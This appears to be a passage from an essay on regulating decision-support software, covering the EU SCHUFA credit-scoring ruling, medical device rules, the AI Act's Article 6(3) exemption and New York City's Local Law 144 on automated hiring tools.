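In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because applicants could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know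 how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling is the clearest legal answer so far to the worry about laundering. The law applied to SCHUFA even though its output was a probability, like "18% over ten years", and a bank employee may well have signed the refusal. Agencies in its position need a legal basis for the decision and must provide safeguards such as human review. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data.

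The Court did not define "strongly", but refusing almost everyone with a low score is enough. It is much less clear whether the Allegheny County hotline would qualify, since its workers closed many of the cases with a mandatory label. A bank's refusals alone do not prove that it deferred to the score, because a bank that examined every file carefully might refuse nearly all the same applicants.

### Medical software and the AI Act

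Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes", however strongly doctors rely on it. The rule sets the software's risk class by the harm a wrong decision could do. In 2017, the Court of Justice took a similar view of the older law when it held that a program that warns doctors about drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. Makers can't easily evade the rule by rewording what the screen displays, but it still depends on what they intend the software for.

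The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to the American exemption. It imposes strict duties on AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

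- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Even software that stops short of a conclusion can't use the "preparatory task" exemption if it profiles people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health, behaviour or finances. A program that translates job applications or sorts them into folders could be exempt, but one that scores the applicants could not. The crisis hotline flag for a man's "risk of violence" would almost certainly count as profiling, even if it was worded as a description.

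Dr. Lund's calculator couldn't use Article 6(3) at all. Medical devices fall under a different part of the Act, which applies the strict duties to AI in any device that needs an outside body to assess it, as devices in Class IIa and above do. (A fixed formula that somebody wrote by hand might not count as AI under the Act, but one that a computer learned from patient data probably would.)

The maker judges for itself whether Article 6(3) applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database, and authorities can overrule it and impose a fine. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the Council and Parliament kept it when they amended the Act in 2026. The same amendments postponed the strict duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. So nobody knows yet how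 many makers will declare their software preparatory, or how often the authorities will disagree.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried letting organizations judge how much influence their software has. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. It applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

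The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that thinks none of these applies can skip the audit without having to tell anyone why.

Even an honest employer could get the answer wrong, because a criterion's weight in a formula can differ from its influence on the ranking. Suppose a company rates candidates from 0 to 10 on an interview (40% of the total), their CV (30%) and a software score (30%). The interview has the largest weight, so the software seems to fall outside the law. But if interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interview shifts a typical candidate's total by only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. If the software's scores have a standard deviation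 of 3, they shift it by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points, more than four times as much.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tools or decided that their tools didn't count.

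The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint helpline never reached the right department.

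Much of this is a failure of enforcement, and a better-funded agency might have made the same law work. But the definition made enforcement harder, because an inspector can't tell from a website how heavily a recruiter relied on a score, and candidates rarely know a score exists.

### Testing the wording or the influence

A company can apply a test of wording before it sells anything. The maker of Dr. Lund's calculator can compare its screen with the FDA's examples and make a fairly good guess about whether the exemption applies. The test's weakness, as critics of the exemption point out, is that the maker can reword the screen without changing what doctors do.

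A test of influence would ignore that change if doctors went on prescribing as before. It could also cover a management target like the one alleged at UnitedHealth. But the company can't know the result in advance, because it depends on how customers use the score. Doctors at Dr. Lund's clinic might weigh the 18% alongside many other facts, while doctors at another clinic might prescribe automatically when they see it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the second clinic's use of the score could make the company responsible for the decision. A ruling can also take years. The German regulator rejected the woman's complaint in June 2020, and the Court ruled three and a half years later.

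Measuring the software's influence is difficult in a small practice. Suppose it flags 20 of Dr. Lund's patients in a month and she prescribes the drug to all of them. A doctor who departs from the flag 14% of the time would still produce a run like that about once in 20 months ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Comparing patients just above and below the 10% line would be more informative, but a single practice would need years to collect enough cases. A maker with hundreds of clinics could collect them in weeks if its contracts let it see what the doctors prescribed.

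Strong influence isn't a fault in itself. Doctors should follow accurate software most of the time, so a ban on influential software would exclude the best products. European law mostly allows such influence but attaches duties to it, such as explanation and human review. New York's Local Law 144 similarly requires audits. These duties work only if someone other than the company decides who owes them, or at least checks the company's decision. Local Law 144 left that decision to employers without requiring them to record it, while the AI Act will at least require companies to record theirs where a regulator can find it.
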